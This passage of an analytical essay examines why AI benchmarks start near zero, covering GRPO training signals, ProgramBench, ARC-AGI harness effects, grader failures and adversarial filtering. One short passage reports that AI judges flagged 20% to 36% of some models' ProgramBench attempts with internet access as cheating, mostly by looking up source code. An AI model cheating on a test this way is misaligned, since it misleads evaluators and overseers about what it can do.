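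Developers can keep hard tests and use easier ones while their models are small. *Olmo 3* (2025), the technical report on an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, describes an easy collection of tests for decisions made with small models and a main collection for later stages. The easy tests distinguish between models with as few as 190 million parameters, and their rankings agree with those on the main tests.

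Another option is to keep the task and change the scoring, since a test that seems uninformative under one scoring rule may be useful under another. Qian and colleagues applied rules much like Hugging Face's to ways of running a test, using 26 models with two billion parameters. Ordinary accuracy gives a model no credit for raising the probability of a correct answer until that answer becomes the most probable one. Scoring the probability itself was more informative for small models, but accuracy became more competitive as models got larger.

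All of these collections are working tools that nobody presents as a survey of what AI can do, but they indirectly affect the public's picture of it. A developer who uses a test every week has reason to maintain it, and already has the software to run it when announcing a finished model. A test that no small model can pass gets none of this attention.

### Training on a task that every attempt fails

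In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks, a grader scores the attempts, and training strengthens whatever led to the higher scores. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a widely used method, compares several attempts at the same task. Beliaev (2026), in *Max Out GRPO Signal*, uses this version:

Aᵢ = rᵢ − mean(r)

Here rᵢ is 1 if attempt i succeeds and 0 if it fails, and the mean covers the whole group. The advantage Aᵢ determines how strongly training pushes the model towards or away from what it did in that attempt. If one attempt in eight succeeds, the mean is 0.125, so the success gets an advantage of 0.875 and each failure gets −0.125. If all eight fail, the mean is 0 and every attempt gets an advantage of 0, so the model learns nothing from the computation used to run them.

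*Self-Retrospection Distillation* (2026) gives an example of eight failed attempts at one problem. Four used up their length allowance without running code, and a fifth ran out after one failed try. The other three ran code until they reached the turn limit, then settled on a program with a faulty design. A teacher would respond differently to these failures, but GRPO gives all eight the same score, and the standard filter would discard the whole group.

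A task can contribute only if the group contains at least one success and one failure. The chance of that depends on the model's success rate:

| Success rate p | p(1 − p) | Chance that eight attempts include both a success and a failure |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.0010 | 0.8% |
| 1% | 0.0099 | 7.7% |
| 5% | 0.0475 | 33.7% |
| 20% | 0.16 | 83.2% |
| 50% | 0.25 | 99.2% |

The middle column, p(1 − p), is the information from item response theory. It also appears in training because it is the variance of a pass/fail result, and comparing either models or attempts requires results that vary. Beliaev gives this variance as one reason to expect the strongest training signal near a 50% success rate, though he relies on experiments as the real evidence. *DRIFT* (2026), which describes another training method, treats success rates from 20% to 80% as the range in which GRPO works reliably.

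Many problems fall outside that range. On Beliaev's set of hard mathematics problems, a model trained with ordinary GRPO solved only about 35% within 16 attempts. *On the Policy Gradient Foundations of Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026) presents the effect as a benefit, a "natural curriculum" that concentrates training on problems at the edge of the model's ability. But a task well beyond that edge contributes nothing to training until something else improves the model.

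*Train Less, Learn More* (2026) reports that models performed worse when the share of problems with no successful attempt was higher, with a correlation of −0.86. This is weak evidence that such problems hold models back, since a weaker model would fail more problems anyway.

*EP-GRPO* (2026) surveys several ways to deal with a group of identical scores. DAPO replaces the group with a new sample, while GRESO saves computing time by trying to predict which tasks will be uninformative and skipping them. Under either method, a task that the model always fails still teaches it nothing. RL-ZVP keeps such groups and constructs a signal from how uncertain the model was about each token. Beliaev's method shows the model the beginning of a correct solution, adjusts the length of this hint to keep the success rate near 50%, and gradually removes it. With the same amount of training computation, a small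 model trained this way was more than twice as accurate on new problems as one trained with ordinary GRPO. This method can make a task that the model always fails useful for training, but it needs a correct solution to start from.

These limits affect what AI companies buy. For Epoch AI's newsletter, Barber and Denain interviewed 18 people at AI companies and at start-ups that build training tasks. Several wanted models to succeed on a task at least 2% to 3% of the time, or at least once in 64 or 128 attempts. A task that a model solves 1% of the time would have about a 53% chance of failing the 64-attempt requirement.

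Buyers have a financial reason to avoid tasks that every attempt fails. Most tasks cost between $200 and $2,000, and Mechanize, a company in this business, estimates that training uses about $2,400 of computing per task. Such a task can therefore waste more in computing than it cost to buy. One founder added that the task might be impossible, but he would accept it if a second person had solved it without seeing the answer.

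This market could also draw people away from building hard public benchmarks. An employee at one start-up estimated that requests for training tasks outnumbered requests for benchmarks by 10 or 20 to one. Someone who could build Rota-100 might earn more by making shorter rota tasks that models sometimes pass. Barber and Denain don't report anyone making that choice, so this is only a plausible effect of the prices and requirements they describe.

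### A useless task can become useful

A good reply is that the information a test gives depends on the model as well as the task. Suppose a model has a 50% chance of managing a ward for a week and a 1% chance of managing it for a month. The week-long test gives about 25 times as much information about the model's ability. Suppose a later model's ability is 4.6 units higher. In the simplest version of item response theory, it passes the week-long test 99% of the time and the month-long test 50% of the time, so the month-long test now gives about 25 times as much information as the week-long one.

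Akhtar and colleagues say that a change such as the arrival of models that reason at length or use tools could end what they call stagnation.

Standard measures can miss this future value even when designed to find it. Zhou and colleagues rate items by "Local Efficiency Headroom", the slope of an item's success curve at the ability of the best current model. The rating is meant to show how useful the item will be for measuring future progress. In the simplest version of the theory, the slope is again p(1 − p), so a task that the best model passes 1% of the time gets the same low rating as one it passes 99% of the time. Yet as models improve, the first task would become more useful and the second even less so.

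The reply doesn't justify every test on which all models score zero, because some tasks are impossible and models may make no progress on others for a decade. But even a builder who felt sure that Rota-100 would be valuable in two years would have reasons to build something else. The builder has to spend the time and money now, and the resulting paper contains a column of zeros and no ranking. Developers choosing between two versions of a model learn nothing from running the test, so few of them run it, and nobody finds its bugs.

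When models start to pass, somebody has to update the harness and check whether the tasks have leaked into training data. By then, another group can test models that pass 20% of its own rota tasks and publish a useful ranking on the first day. Developers may well adopt that benchmark instead, even though the first group had the idea two years earlier. This argument rests on incentives whose strength nobody has measured. Those incentives can also favour building such a test, since one that every model fails may attract attention for that reason.

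The market for training tasks shows that people will pay for tasks that models always fail when they expect to benefit themselves. One of Barber and Denain's interviewees suggested buying a mixture of tasks with success rates of 0%, 5% and 30%, because the tasks at 0% become learnable after some training. The company that buys those tasks can then use them later in its own training. The group behind Rota-100, by contrast, would need a funder willing to pay for work that mostly benefits others.

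## When every model scores zero, has the model failed or the test?

When every attempt at a training task fails, a company may ask whether anyone could do it. Readers have the same reason to doubt a benchmark on which every model scores zero. The models may lack the skill, but the tasks may also be impossible, the rule for passing may be too strict, the grader may mark correct answers wrong, or the harness may lack something the models need.

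A middling score removes much of this doubt. If a model passes 40 of the 100 months in Rota-100, and someone confirms that those rotas are good, then at least 40 months are possible, the grader can accept a good rota, and the harness works well enough for a model to use it. The other 60 months could still be broken. If every model scores zero, the builder needs separate evidence that the months are possible, that the grader accepts good rotas, and that the harness works.

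Suppose, using invented numbers, that 100 builders each draft a benchmark. Ten of the benchmarks have a fault that makes every task impossible to pass, and models lack the skills for nine of the other 90. That produces 19 zeros, ten of them caused by faults. When drafts are this unreliable, a builder who sees a zero should suspect the test before the models. If investigating would take too much work, the cautious choice is to withhold the result. If all 19 builders do that, nine true zeros go unreported along with the ten false ones, which makes AI look better than it is even though no builder intended that.

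### How ProgramBench arrived at zero

Some builders publish anyway. *ProgramBench* (Yang, Lieret and colleagues, May 2026) tested whether models can rebuild existing software. The model receives a working program and its documentation, but not the source code, and has to write a new program that behaves the same way. The 200 programs range from small command-line tools to FFmpeg, which processes audio and video, and the interpreter for the PHP programming language.

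The model can run the original any number of times and write its own version in any language, but it has no internet access. In trials with access, a panel of AI judges flagged 20% to 36% of attempts by three of the four models as cheating, mostly for looking up the source code.

The model never sees the tests. An AI agent wrote most of them by running the original programs on many inputs and recording their behavior, and took the rest from the programs' existing tests. The median program has 770 tests, and one has 14,645. A model solves a task only if its version of the program passes every test.

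None of the nine models solved any task. Claude Opus 4.7 came closest, passing at least 95% of the tests on six of the 200 tasks (3%). Six of the models never reached that level. Because each model failed all 200 tasks, the 95% upper confidence bound on its success rate is about 1.5%.

Averaged over all the tasks, Claude Opus 4.6 passed 52.0% of the tests and GPT-5 mini passed 15.9%. So the zeros didn't arise because the grader couldn't run the models' programs or because the harness kept the models from building them. It was still unclear whether a perfect score was possible, and whether it makes sense to require one.

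The rule that a program must pass every test is very sensitive to small errors. If a rebuilt program has a 99% chance of passing each of 770 tests, and the results are independent, its chance of passing them all is 0.99^770, or about 0.04%. At 99.9% per test, the chance is about 46%. In practice, one bug tends to make many tests fail at once, so the chance would rise less sharply, but a model could still improve a great deal while its score stayed at zero. Yang and colleagues defend the rule by arguing that a single failed test can reveal a fundamental flaw, and that the share of tests passed doesn't reliably measure how much of a program works.

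The setup may also have held some models back. GPT-5.4 made only 16 calls per task on average and typically wrote almost all of its code in a single step. Yang and colleagues infer that the limits did not constrain performance, because in 98.1% of runs the model chose to submit its work before time ran out. This is good evidence that the time limit was not the cause, but a model that stops early may not be doing the best it can. The scores of all three GPT models rose by 4.2% when the researchers made models avoid the original program's language, so the standard setup did not show the best these models could do.

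### Could anyone have passed?

Yang and colleagues did not test people on the tasks. They guess that an average task could take a person or team days, weeks or even months, but argue that the tasks are "solvable by construction". The original program passes every test, because the researchers discarded any test it failed. The model can also run the original, so it can observe any behaviour that a test checks.

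Soon after the release, a critic objected that a model can only observe a behaviour if it has a reason to look for it. In an extreme case, a program could behave normally until somebody typed a secret word. The critic's real example was seqtk, a tool for processing biological sequences. According to the critic, the hidden tests for seqtk use two subcommands that are missing from the documentation given to the model, one that finds runs of a repeated letter and one that counts short sequences.

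Yang and colleagues claim the opposite. They audited all 200 tasks and report that no test uses an option or subcommand missing from the program's documentation. They also looked for supported behaviour absent from everything the model receives, and found none. Unless the two sides mean different things by documentation, one of them is wrong about seqtk. A third party could check by reading the documents and help messages the model receives, then searching the tests for the two subcommands.

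The strict rule makes this disagreement over two obscure subcommands matter more than it otherwise would. If one test in a thousand were unfair, a program with 770 tests would have about a 54% chance of including at least one, and nobody could reasonably expect a model to solve a program that did. An audit would have to be nearly perfect to protect a score that depends on every test. If the score were the share of tests passed, the same unfair tests would lower a model's score by about 0.1 percentage points.

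Another complaint was that the original programs fail some of the tests written for them, 79 in one case. These tests don't count towards the score, so they can't explain the zeros. But they show that the agent writing the tests makes mistakes, and running the original program catches only some of those mistakes. For instance, a test that requires an undocumented subcommand would still count, because the original program passes it.

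Other readers asked how people would do. If skilled engineers also scored zero, we would learn little about the difference between AI and people. One engineer who had attempted such tasks for Epoch's MirrorCode did not recall ever getting a perfect score, even though its builders had tried to filter out unfair programs. The tasks were hard partly because a faithful copy has to reproduce the original's bugs. A human failure doesn't make a task impossible, but a human pass may be hard to obtain as proof that it can be done, particularly when the work takes weeks. One reader suggested testing people who have the latest AI models to help them.

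John Yang, one of the two lead authors, said in Snorkel AI's interview *Benchtalks #2* (2026) that the sceptical comments were helpful and that benchmarks are moving on to work that people can't easily do themselves. He said he couldn't write FFmpeg from scratch in a month, but perhaps a model could. He also expected to "get it wrong in some ways". The difficulty of such work is a fair reason for not having a human baseline, but it doesn't answer the specific complaint about seqtk.

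### What the first solution settled

About a week after the launch, GPT-5.5 solved a task. Kilian Lieret, the other lead author, reports in *The first ProgramBench task was just solved by GPT 5.5 high/xhigh* (2026) that the model succeeded at two high reasoning settings, using C in one run and Python in the other. SuanNi, in *GPT‑5.5 Beats Claude on the Zero‑Score Programming Benchmark*, identifies the program as cmatrix, which fills a terminal with falling characters. Yang and colleagues list cmatrix among their easy tasks.

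On 13 May, Doroshenko (2026) reported in *AI Benchmark Digest* that GPT-5.5 had scored 0.5%, or one program. The model had also passed nearly all of the tests on 13.5% of the tasks, or 27 programs.

Going from zero to one is weak evidence of progress, because a launch model with the same 0.5% success rate could easily have scored zero. The near misses are better evidence, because 27 programs is well above Claude Opus 4.7's six at launch. That comparison still mixes a change of model with a change of settings, since the launch results used each company's defaults. But Lieret says GPT-5.5 was significantly better than Opus 4.7 on every measure when both ran at the "xhigh" setting.

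The solution disproves the claim that the whole benchmark is impossible, because it shows that a model can learn enough about at least one program to rebuild it without the internet and pass every hidden test. Success in two languages also suggests that this program's tests don't depend on how the original was written.

A pass on one program is very little evidence about the other 199. The criticism was that a program may have features nobody would think to look for. A simple program that draws falling characters has room for few such features, while FFmpeg has room for a great many. The pass is also not evidence about whether the seqtk tests are fair.

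Readers could answer that question from the individual results. Stanford AIMS Lab's *ProgramBench* page offers task-by-task scores for 12 models and complete records of what the models did. If a strong attempt at seqtk failed only the tests of the two disputed subcommands, and the materials never mentioned those subcommands, the critic would be right about that task. If good attempts also failed many tests of documented features, those failures would explain the zero on seqtk even without a hidden subcommand.

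### Puzzles with no solution

In an earlier dispute, some of the zeros did come from impossible tasks. In *The Illusion of Thinking* (2025), Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple tested models on four kinds of puzzle, gradually increasing the size of the puzzles. Accuracy fell to zero beyond a certain size. The researchers took this as evidence of a basic limit on the models' reasoning.

One of the puzzles is to get pairs of people across a river in a small boat, with rules about who may be left with whom. If the boat holds three people, the puzzle has no solution for six or more pairs. The study included puzzles of that size and counted the models' answers as failures, as Alex Lawsen pointed out in a rebuttal, *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (2025).

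Lawsen's other objection concerned the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of disks between pegs. A stack of n disks takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves, which is 1,023 for ten disks and 32,767 for fifteen. The models had to write out every move, so the solution to a large enough puzzle would be longer than any answer they could give. In a small test, Lawsen instead asked models for a short program that would print the moves for fifteen disks, and they did well.

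However, a program tests whether a model knows the method, while a written list also tests whether it can carry out thousands of steps without a mistake. That is a real skill too, so a model that makes a mistake has failed, as long as the list fits within the limit.

The two faults don't explain all of the failures. The Apple researchers found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet could solve the Tower of Hanoi with five disks, which takes 31 moves, but not the river puzzle with three pairs, which takes 11. That river puzzle is solvable and its answer is short. The study therefore contained both real failures and false ones, and readers could not tell them apart from its accuracy curves.

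### Answers that the grader could not read

Even when the tasks are possible, the grader has to find the model's answer in its response. In *What FLARE's Published Numbers Actually Measure*, Cao, Gang and Veluri (2026) examined this step in FLARE, a collection of financial tasks. They ran six small open models with two prompt formats and four limits on response length, which gave 192 combinations on the four main tasks. They compared each combination with a program that always gives the most common answer.

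The models did better than the trivial program in 15 combinations, tied with it in 24 and did worse in 153. In 103 of those 153, the grader found a usable answer in fewer than 90% of the responses, and in 40 it found one in fewer than 10%. In those 40, the score mostly measures whether the model produced something the grader could read.

On one task, models had to classify 200 borrowers as good or bad credit risks. A small DeepSeek model named neither option in any of its responses. A grading rule that counts these responses as wrong gives the model 0%. FLARE's rule for this task fills in "good" when it can't find an answer, so the same responses score 66%, the same as a program that always answers "good". The published score would have looked respectable and hidden the model's failure to answer.

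Another task consists of yes-or-no questions about news headlines, and its grader accepts only a response that is exactly "Yes". One model correctly answered "Yes" and then repeated the word a few lines later, so the grader recorded "No". Cao and colleagues found signs of this problem in published results, where nine of 34 scores match, to four decimal places, the score a model gets if it never produces an exact "Yes".

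A better grader would not have revealed much hidden skill, though. At the longest response length, 1,296 responses on the four main tasks had no usable answer, and none of those named an option anywhere. Where the grader did find answers, average accuracy was still about seven points below the trivial program's. On the headlines task, Cao and colleagues tried to repair five sets of results by cutting each response off at the first line break. Two sets improved and three got worse.

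These models were small, and the longest response allowed was 128 tokens, so the results are weak evidence about frontier models. But the results show why a low score should be reported with the share of responses the grader could read. A model that answered all 200 credit questions badly would warrant a quite different conclusion from one that answered none.

### One model in two harnesses

A model can also do badly because the harness discards information about what it was doing. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of turn-based games without instructions, so the player has to work out the rules and the goal. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the model's best score was 62.7% in one harness and 99.9% in another. Both scores were published on the same day in September 2026.

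In the first, the Standard harness, the model carries forward only the notes it chooses to keep. The second, the Provider Adapter, preserves the model's hidden reasoning from one request to the next and condenses long conversations. The difference is even larger when both harnesses use the same reasoning-effort setting. At the "low" setting, GPT-6 Astra scored 17.5% with the Standard harness and 98.0% with the Provider Adapter.

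The model probably lost the missing 82.5 points because its notes left out things it needed later. People can solve all of the games, so the tasks are possible, and the model worked out the rules in the other harness. Which score is right depends on the question. ARC Prize uses the Standard harness to compare models under identical, minimal conditions, and it thinks a future system with human-level general ability should succeed there. The Provider Adapter shows what a model can do with the memory features its developer built for it.

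Neither score is near zero, so this case doesn't prove that a better harness would turn a zero into a pass. But if a harness can account for 80 points, a builder who has tried only one shouldn't be confident that a zero shows a missing skill. This also applies to ProgramBench, where all nine models used one simple harness. Yang and colleagues chose it because it favours no particular model, which makes sense for comparing models but is less suited to testing whether any of them can do the task.

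### Checks that make a zero credible

A solvability proof is evidence that a person or system can do a task under the test's conditions. The obvious proof is a person who passes. *EMRB* (Zhang, Ji and colleagues, 2026) shows what a benchmark builder can do without such a person. It asks models to analyse raw radio signals by writing and running code, and its 200 problems span five levels of difficulty. On the hardest level, which asks for system designs, the 14 models averaged 21.2% and the best scored 39.8%. On six of the scoring criteria, no model earned full marks in 560 attempts.

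The easiest check was to test the grader. Zhang and colleagues wrote the correct answers in the format that models have to use and graded them the same way. They got full marks on every problem. If a problem had a requirement that no answer could satisfy, or if the grader couldn't read the required format, some of these answers would have lost marks.

This check would have missed FLARE's problem with headlines, because that grader gives an exact "Yes" full marks, so a builder also has to look at the responses models give. Replaying the answers also doesn't show that anyone could work them out from the materials. ProgramBench passes this check, since the original programs pass all the tests that count, but that doesn't answer its critic's complaint.

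Zhang and colleagues also calculated a combined score from the best result that any model achieved on each part of each problem. At the four easier levels, this score was between 98.8% and 99.8%, so nearly all of the points that one model missed were earned by another. At the hardest level, it was only 53.2%. This check takes almost no extra work because it uses results that the builder already has, but it doesn't help with a true zero, where every model fails every part.

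For that level, the researchers wrote a program of about 1,000 lines that analyses the signals with conventional methods. Like the models, it reads only the signal file and the question, not the settings that generated the signals. It scored 75.7 out of 100, nearly twice the best model's score, even though it skips questions worth 18 points. It scored 93.1% and 70.8% on two of the six criteria that every model had failed. A separate program met another of the six criteria on 34 of 40 problems.

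This is strong evidence that most of the missing points are reachable. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the low scores reflect the limits of current models, not of the task. The two programs support that conclusion for three of the six criteria, and the other three need separate evidence. People who designed the benchmark also wrote the solver. Its success proves that the signals contain the answers, but not that someone new to the problems would find the right method in the 15 turns a model gets.

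Changing the harness gave mixed results. Zhang and colleagues built a harness that first maps the signals with a fixed program and later makes the model review its answers. At the hardest level, it raised GPT-5.5's score from 34.5% to 48.2%. With the map alone, Gemini 3.5 Flash's score fell from 28.3% to 11.0%. If one alternative harness doesn't help, that is therefore weak evidence that no harness would.

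For Rota-100, the equivalent of the solver is the ward manager who completed all 100 months. Her success proves that the test is solvable only if she worked under the same conditions as the models. If she telephoned nurses to ask who could cover a shift, while the models could only send messages that the simulated nurses often ignored, her rotas would show that the job is possible, but the test might still be impossible. The group would then have to pay her to repeat all 100 simulated months with the same inbox, calendar and notes as the models.

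## Do benchmarks that start near zero disprove the claim?

Paying a ward manager to work through 100 simulated months is expensive, and models may score only zeros on the resulting test. Yet several groups have paid for comparable evidence and published the low scores, as Yang and colleagues did with ProgramBench. These benchmarks are the best evidence against the claim that builders avoid testing what models can't do, and some of their builders set out to find failures.

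### Puzzles that people can solve

ZeroBench, from early 2025, has 100 questions about images. One shows a restaurant menu and asks how much it would cost, in Hong Kong dollars, to order one of everything. All 20 models tested scored 0% on a single attempt. The benchmark's builders wanted a test this hard. They said the top scores on popular visual benchmarks were in many cases rising every month, leaving less room to measure further progress, and they promote ZeroBench as leaving as much room as possible.

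Models that all score zero can't be ranked, so the builders also wrote 334 subquestions, such as how many items the menu lists. The best model, a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, scored 24.3% on these. Each main question has three or four subquestions on average, and a model with a 24% chance on each would get them all right about 1% of the time. We would therefore expect scores of roughly zero on the main questions from models that have trouble counting things and reading prices.

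*ARC Prize 2025* (2026), a technical report on the competition built around the ARC-AGI puzzles, describes every version of them as "easy for humans, hard for AI". In ARC-AGI-2, released in March 2025, a few examples show one coloured grid turning into another, and the solver has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. Chollet, Knoop and colleagues (2025), in *ARC-AGI-2*, report that each task kept in the benchmark was solved by at least two members of the public. No AI system scored above 3.0% in May 2025.

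Chollet and colleagues generally don't treat scores under 5% as meaningful, because lucky guesses at a pattern can produce them. This conflicts with one of their goals, which was to separate systems better than ARC-AGI-1 had. Seven systems that scored from 17% to 56% on the old test all scored between 0.9% and 3.0% on the new one. A 2020 program that searched through combinations of hand-written rules scored higher than OpenAI's o1-pro.

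ARC-AGI-3, the set of games without instructions, followed in March 2026. The best score at launch was 0.50%, from Claude Opus 4.6. The ARC Prize Foundation's paper *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) says the series exists to measure the "residual gap" between AI and human-level general intelligence. Games that models already played well would not measure that gap, so launch scores almost had to be low.

ARC Prize also had to show that people could play the games. Ten members of the public tried each game, and at least two had to finish every level the first time they played it. ARC Prize puts the cost at about $12.78 per attempt before bonuses, so ten attempts cost about $128, far less than it would cost to show that people can do a month's work on a ward.

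The scoring rule pushes weak results further towards zero. For each level, the score is the square of the model's efficiency:

level score = (human actions / model actions)²

A model that completes a level using ten times as many actions as the human baseline gets 1% for that level. Later levels count for more, so the first of five levels contributes only a fifteenth of a game's score. A model that finishes the first level of every game, using about 3.7 times the human number of actions, and then gets stuck would score 0.5%, the same as Opus 4.6 at launch.

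Some of the zeros also depended on the harness. In a variant of one public game, Opus 4.6 scored 0.0% without a specially built harness and 97.1% with one. In another game it scored 0.0% both ways. *ARC-AGI-3* gives this as a reason to keep such harnesses out of the official scores, since they had been designed around a few of the games. But the gap also shows that the launch figure depended partly on a choice about how much help to allow.

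### Exam questions and freelance jobs

Humanity's Last Exam is a set of 2,500 academic questions from the Center for AI Safety, a research non-profit, and Scale AI, a company that supplies data to AI developers. In the paper of the same name, Phan, Gatti and colleagues (2025) say they built it because models were already scoring close to the maximum on older tests such as MMLU. They offered $500,000 in prizes for questions and rejected any that leading models could answer.

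The best model tested on the whole exam, OpenAI's o1, scored 8.0%, and GPT-4o scored 2.7%. With 2,500 questions, that difference is much larger than chance would produce. The exam could therefore distinguish between models, so scores started low but not near zero. This makes the exam weaker evidence against the claim than its reputation suggests.

The *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) did start near zero. It contains 240 projects, most of them jobs that freelancers had already completed for clients, including architectural plans, animations and video games. An agent succeeds on a project if human judges decide that a reasonable client would accept its work. Manus, the best of the six agents, succeeded on six projects (2.5%) and the worst on two (0.8%), a difference that could easily arise by chance.

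This case matters more than the puzzles because the builders sampled real work instead of choosing projects that were hard for AI. They wanted to measure how much paid remote work AI could automate, and they started from the categories of work on Upwork. The median job had taken a person 11.5 hours. The low scores therefore came from something much closer to the fair sample of skills that the weak claim is about.

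They also prepared for scores near zero by adding a measure that could rank agents even if they nearly always failed. Judges compared pairs of agents to see whose work came closer to what the client wanted, and the researchers converted these choices into Elo ratings. Manus got 509 and Gemini 2.5 Pro got 411, against 1,000 for the human freelancers. The 98-point gap between the two agents means that judges would prefer Manus's work by odds of about 1.8 to 1.

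### How quickly the scores rose

Other builders would have had little reason to copy these tests if scores had stayed at zero. Scores rose quickly on most of the tests that have later results. A dash in the table means that the builders' reports discussed here do not give the figure.

| Benchmark | Launch | Best early score | Later score | Time to 10% | Time to 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam | January 2025 | 8.0% | 13.4%, text questions only | — | — |
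| ZeroBench | Early 2025 | 0% | — | — | — |
| ARC-AGI-2 | March 2025 | 3.0% (May 2025) | 24%, winner of the 2025 competition | Under a year | — |
| Remote Labor Index | October 2025 | 2.5% | 15.8% (mid-2026) | About 8 months | Not by mid-2026 |
| ARC-AGI-3 | March 2026 | 0.5% | 62.7% (September 2026) | Within about 6 months | Within about 6 months |

The ARC-AGI-3 figure is GPT-6 Astra's score in the Standard harness. The benchmark's designers wrongly expected people to remain more efficient than AI. ARC Prize found that, with the more generous Provider Adapter, the model needed fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels.

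The winning entry on ARC-AGI-2 used a model with only four billion parameters, so 24% is a poor guide to what the largest models could do. *ARC-AGI-3* says that their progress on the older test shows they "excel at reasoning", but suggests that some of it came from training on huge numbers of similar puzzles, whether or not the companies intended this. One clue is that Gemini 3 Deep Think used the correct colour names for the puzzles' numbers, although the prompt neither mentioned ARC-AGI nor explained which number meant which colour.

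Scores on the leaderboard in Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)* rose so slowly at first that the benchmark could have seemed stuck. Gemini 3 Pro completed three projects, one more than Gemini 2.5 Pro, and GPT-5.2 only matched the launch record. Claude Opus 4.6 then scored 4.2%, Opus 4.8 scored 8.3% and Claude Fable 5 scored 15.8%.

The test setup changed along with the models. At launch, each project had a computing budget of $30. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that the budget for the newest models was $50, or $150 for Fable 5, and that a second agent criticised each piece of work before submission. The older models kept their old scores, so the leaderboard doesn't separate the effect of better models from the effect of the new setup.

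Fable 5's exact score has also changed. The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs* reported 16.1%, based on the 218 projects that judges could assess before the US government restricted access to the model. If Fable 5 had failed all the other projects, it would still have scored 14.6%, so its score is above 10% either way.

### Zeros made by filtering

Humanity's Last Exam used adversarial filtering. Expert contributors made more than 70,000 attempts to submit a question, and about 13,000 questions that the models got wrong went to human reviewers. Some attempts were probably new versions of the same question, but models still seem to have correctly answered most of what the contributors tried, and the published exam leaves those questions out.

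Filtering has a side effect when a model's answers vary from one run to the next. Suppose a builder has 1,000 questions. A model has a 60% chance of answering each of the first 500 and no chance on the rest, so we expect it to score 30%. The builder runs it once and keeps the questions it misses:

500 × 0.4 + 500 = 700

By construction, the model's score on these 700 questions is zero. But 200 of them are questions it usually gets right and happened to miss. If the builder runs the same model again, it answers about 120 of those 200:

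120 / 700 ≈ 17%

A chart would show a rise from 0% to 17%, and the model hasn't changed at all.

A stricter filter nearly removes the effect. If the builder runs the model five times and keeps only the questions it misses every time, about five of the first 500 remain by chance. The model then scores about 0.6% on the remaining 505. But five runs cost five times as much as one, and they guard only against chance misses by that one model.

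Suppose a second model is just as good but has different strengths. It also has a 60% chance on 500 of the 1,000 questions, but the first model can answer only 250 of these. After the single-run filter, the second model can answer 350 of the 700 remaining questions, each with a 60% chance, so it scores 30%. This makes it look almost twice as good as the first model, although the two would be expected to score the same on the full set.

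Ovcharov (2026), in *Gated Against One Model, Open to the Next*, found a case in which a filter worked against one model and failed against another. The filter was meant to remove questions from a multiple-choice exam for Ukrainian judges if a model could answer them from the four options alone. Given only the options, Claude Haiku 4.5 answered correctly 38% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. Ovcharov ran Haiku on each item this way eight times and dropped those it got right at least five times. On the remaining 8,128 items, Haiku scored 20%, but GPT-5.6, which was not used in the filtering, scored 52%.

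Unlike the exam's filter, which targeted questions that were easy to answer, this one targeted questions that were easy to guess. The lesson about relying on one model still applies, but only to a limited extent. Ovcharov tested 18 other models and found that only four still scored well above what they would get from their habit of picking certain answer positions. The filter worked for most models but failed for some of the strongest, whose scores people watch most closely.

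Phan and colleagues attribute the scores above zero on their exam to questions that models answer inconsistently. They chose to keep these questions rather than filter more strictly, and they warn that small rises near zero are not strong evidence of progress. *TruthfulQA* (2021), an older test of whether models repeat common falsehoods, reports results separately for its 437 filtered and 380 unfiltered questions, so readers can check whether the two sets give similar results.

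METR's objection, that builders choose tasks current models struggle with, would hold even if every model gave the same answers each time. In the example, a model that always answered the first 500 questions correctly would score 0% on the filtered set every time, even though it could answer half of the original collection.

ZeroBench's five-attempt results help show how much of the benchmark's zero score is due to luck. In the example with 700 questions, a model given five attempts would solve about 28% of them at least once, and about 2% all five times. On ZeroBench, most models solved between 1% and 3% at least once, the best solved 7%, and none solved any question all five times. Nearly all of these questions really were beyond the models' abilities.

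Even so, 0% is slightly too low. The official zero came from a single run in which the model always chose the most probable next token. The 7% came from giving Gemini 2 Flash Thinking five attempts at each question, with some randomness allowed. It solved seven questions between one and four times each, which is an average of between 1.4% and 5.6% over its 500 attempts. If a newer model scored 3% with randomness allowed, that might be no improvement on Gemini's launch result.

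### The zeros that builders want

The strong form of the claim is that benchmarks that start near zero almost never appear. Counting ProgramBench, five appeared between early 2025 and May 2026. Nobody has counted what share of all benchmarks they make up, and the share may be small. But they do refute the usual explanation for the strong form, that near-zero scores are too embarrassing or too useless to publish, because all five groups published these scores prominently as their main finding.

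The builders of these benchmarks also had something to gain from low starting scores. On Epoch AI's podcast, Adamczewski pointed out that if every other benchmark were saturated, the one team with an unsaturated benchmark would be in great demand. A test that models fail also clearly shows the public the gap between AI and people, and the ARC Prize Foundation needs low scores to measure that gap.

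These benchmarks don't disprove the weak form of the claim, because they cover a narrow range of skills. A score near zero seems easiest to publish when somebody can check the answers, people can do the task, and models might soon improve. The ARC-AGI games meet all three conditions. Humanity's Last Exam has known answers, and Phan and colleagues thought at launch that models could plausibly exceed 50% by the end of 2025. ProgramBench is a partial exception because nobody had shown that a person could pass it, and critics faulted its builders for this.

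A skill can be benchmarked even if people have to grade the results. Three people assess every project in the Remote Labor Index, and each takes about 11 minutes, or roughly 137 hours in total for each new agent. That is a lot of work, but less than the 200 hours a ward manager would need to grade Rota-100. The work of grading cannot be the whole reason nobody has built a test like Rota-100.

Mazeika and colleagues judged 43 of Upwork's 64 categories of work suitable and ended up with projects from 23. They excluded work that requires talking to the client (such as tutoring), work done in a team (such as project management), and work whose results take time to appear. Running a ward has all of these features. They say such work doesn't fit a standard, repeatable test, and nothing suggests that they were avoiding low scores. Still, the broadest benchmark that started near zero omits the same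 skills that were missing from the O\*NET tables.

*What do "economic value" benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026) describes the tasks in the Remote Labor Index and two similar benchmarks as well defined and relatively self-contained. When a freelancer receives a brief and returns a file, the client has already removed the messier part of the work. If models score 2.5% on such jobs, their scores on the excluded work could be just as low, but nobody has measured them.

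In the areas that benchmarks do cover, selection may even make AI look worse than it is. An exam that excludes every question models can answer gives them lower scores on academic questions than a fair sample would. Builders can therefore overstate AI's failures at one kind of task while leaving other kinds untested, and counting the benchmarks that start near zero would not reveal either problem.

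### Benchmarks that stayed at zero

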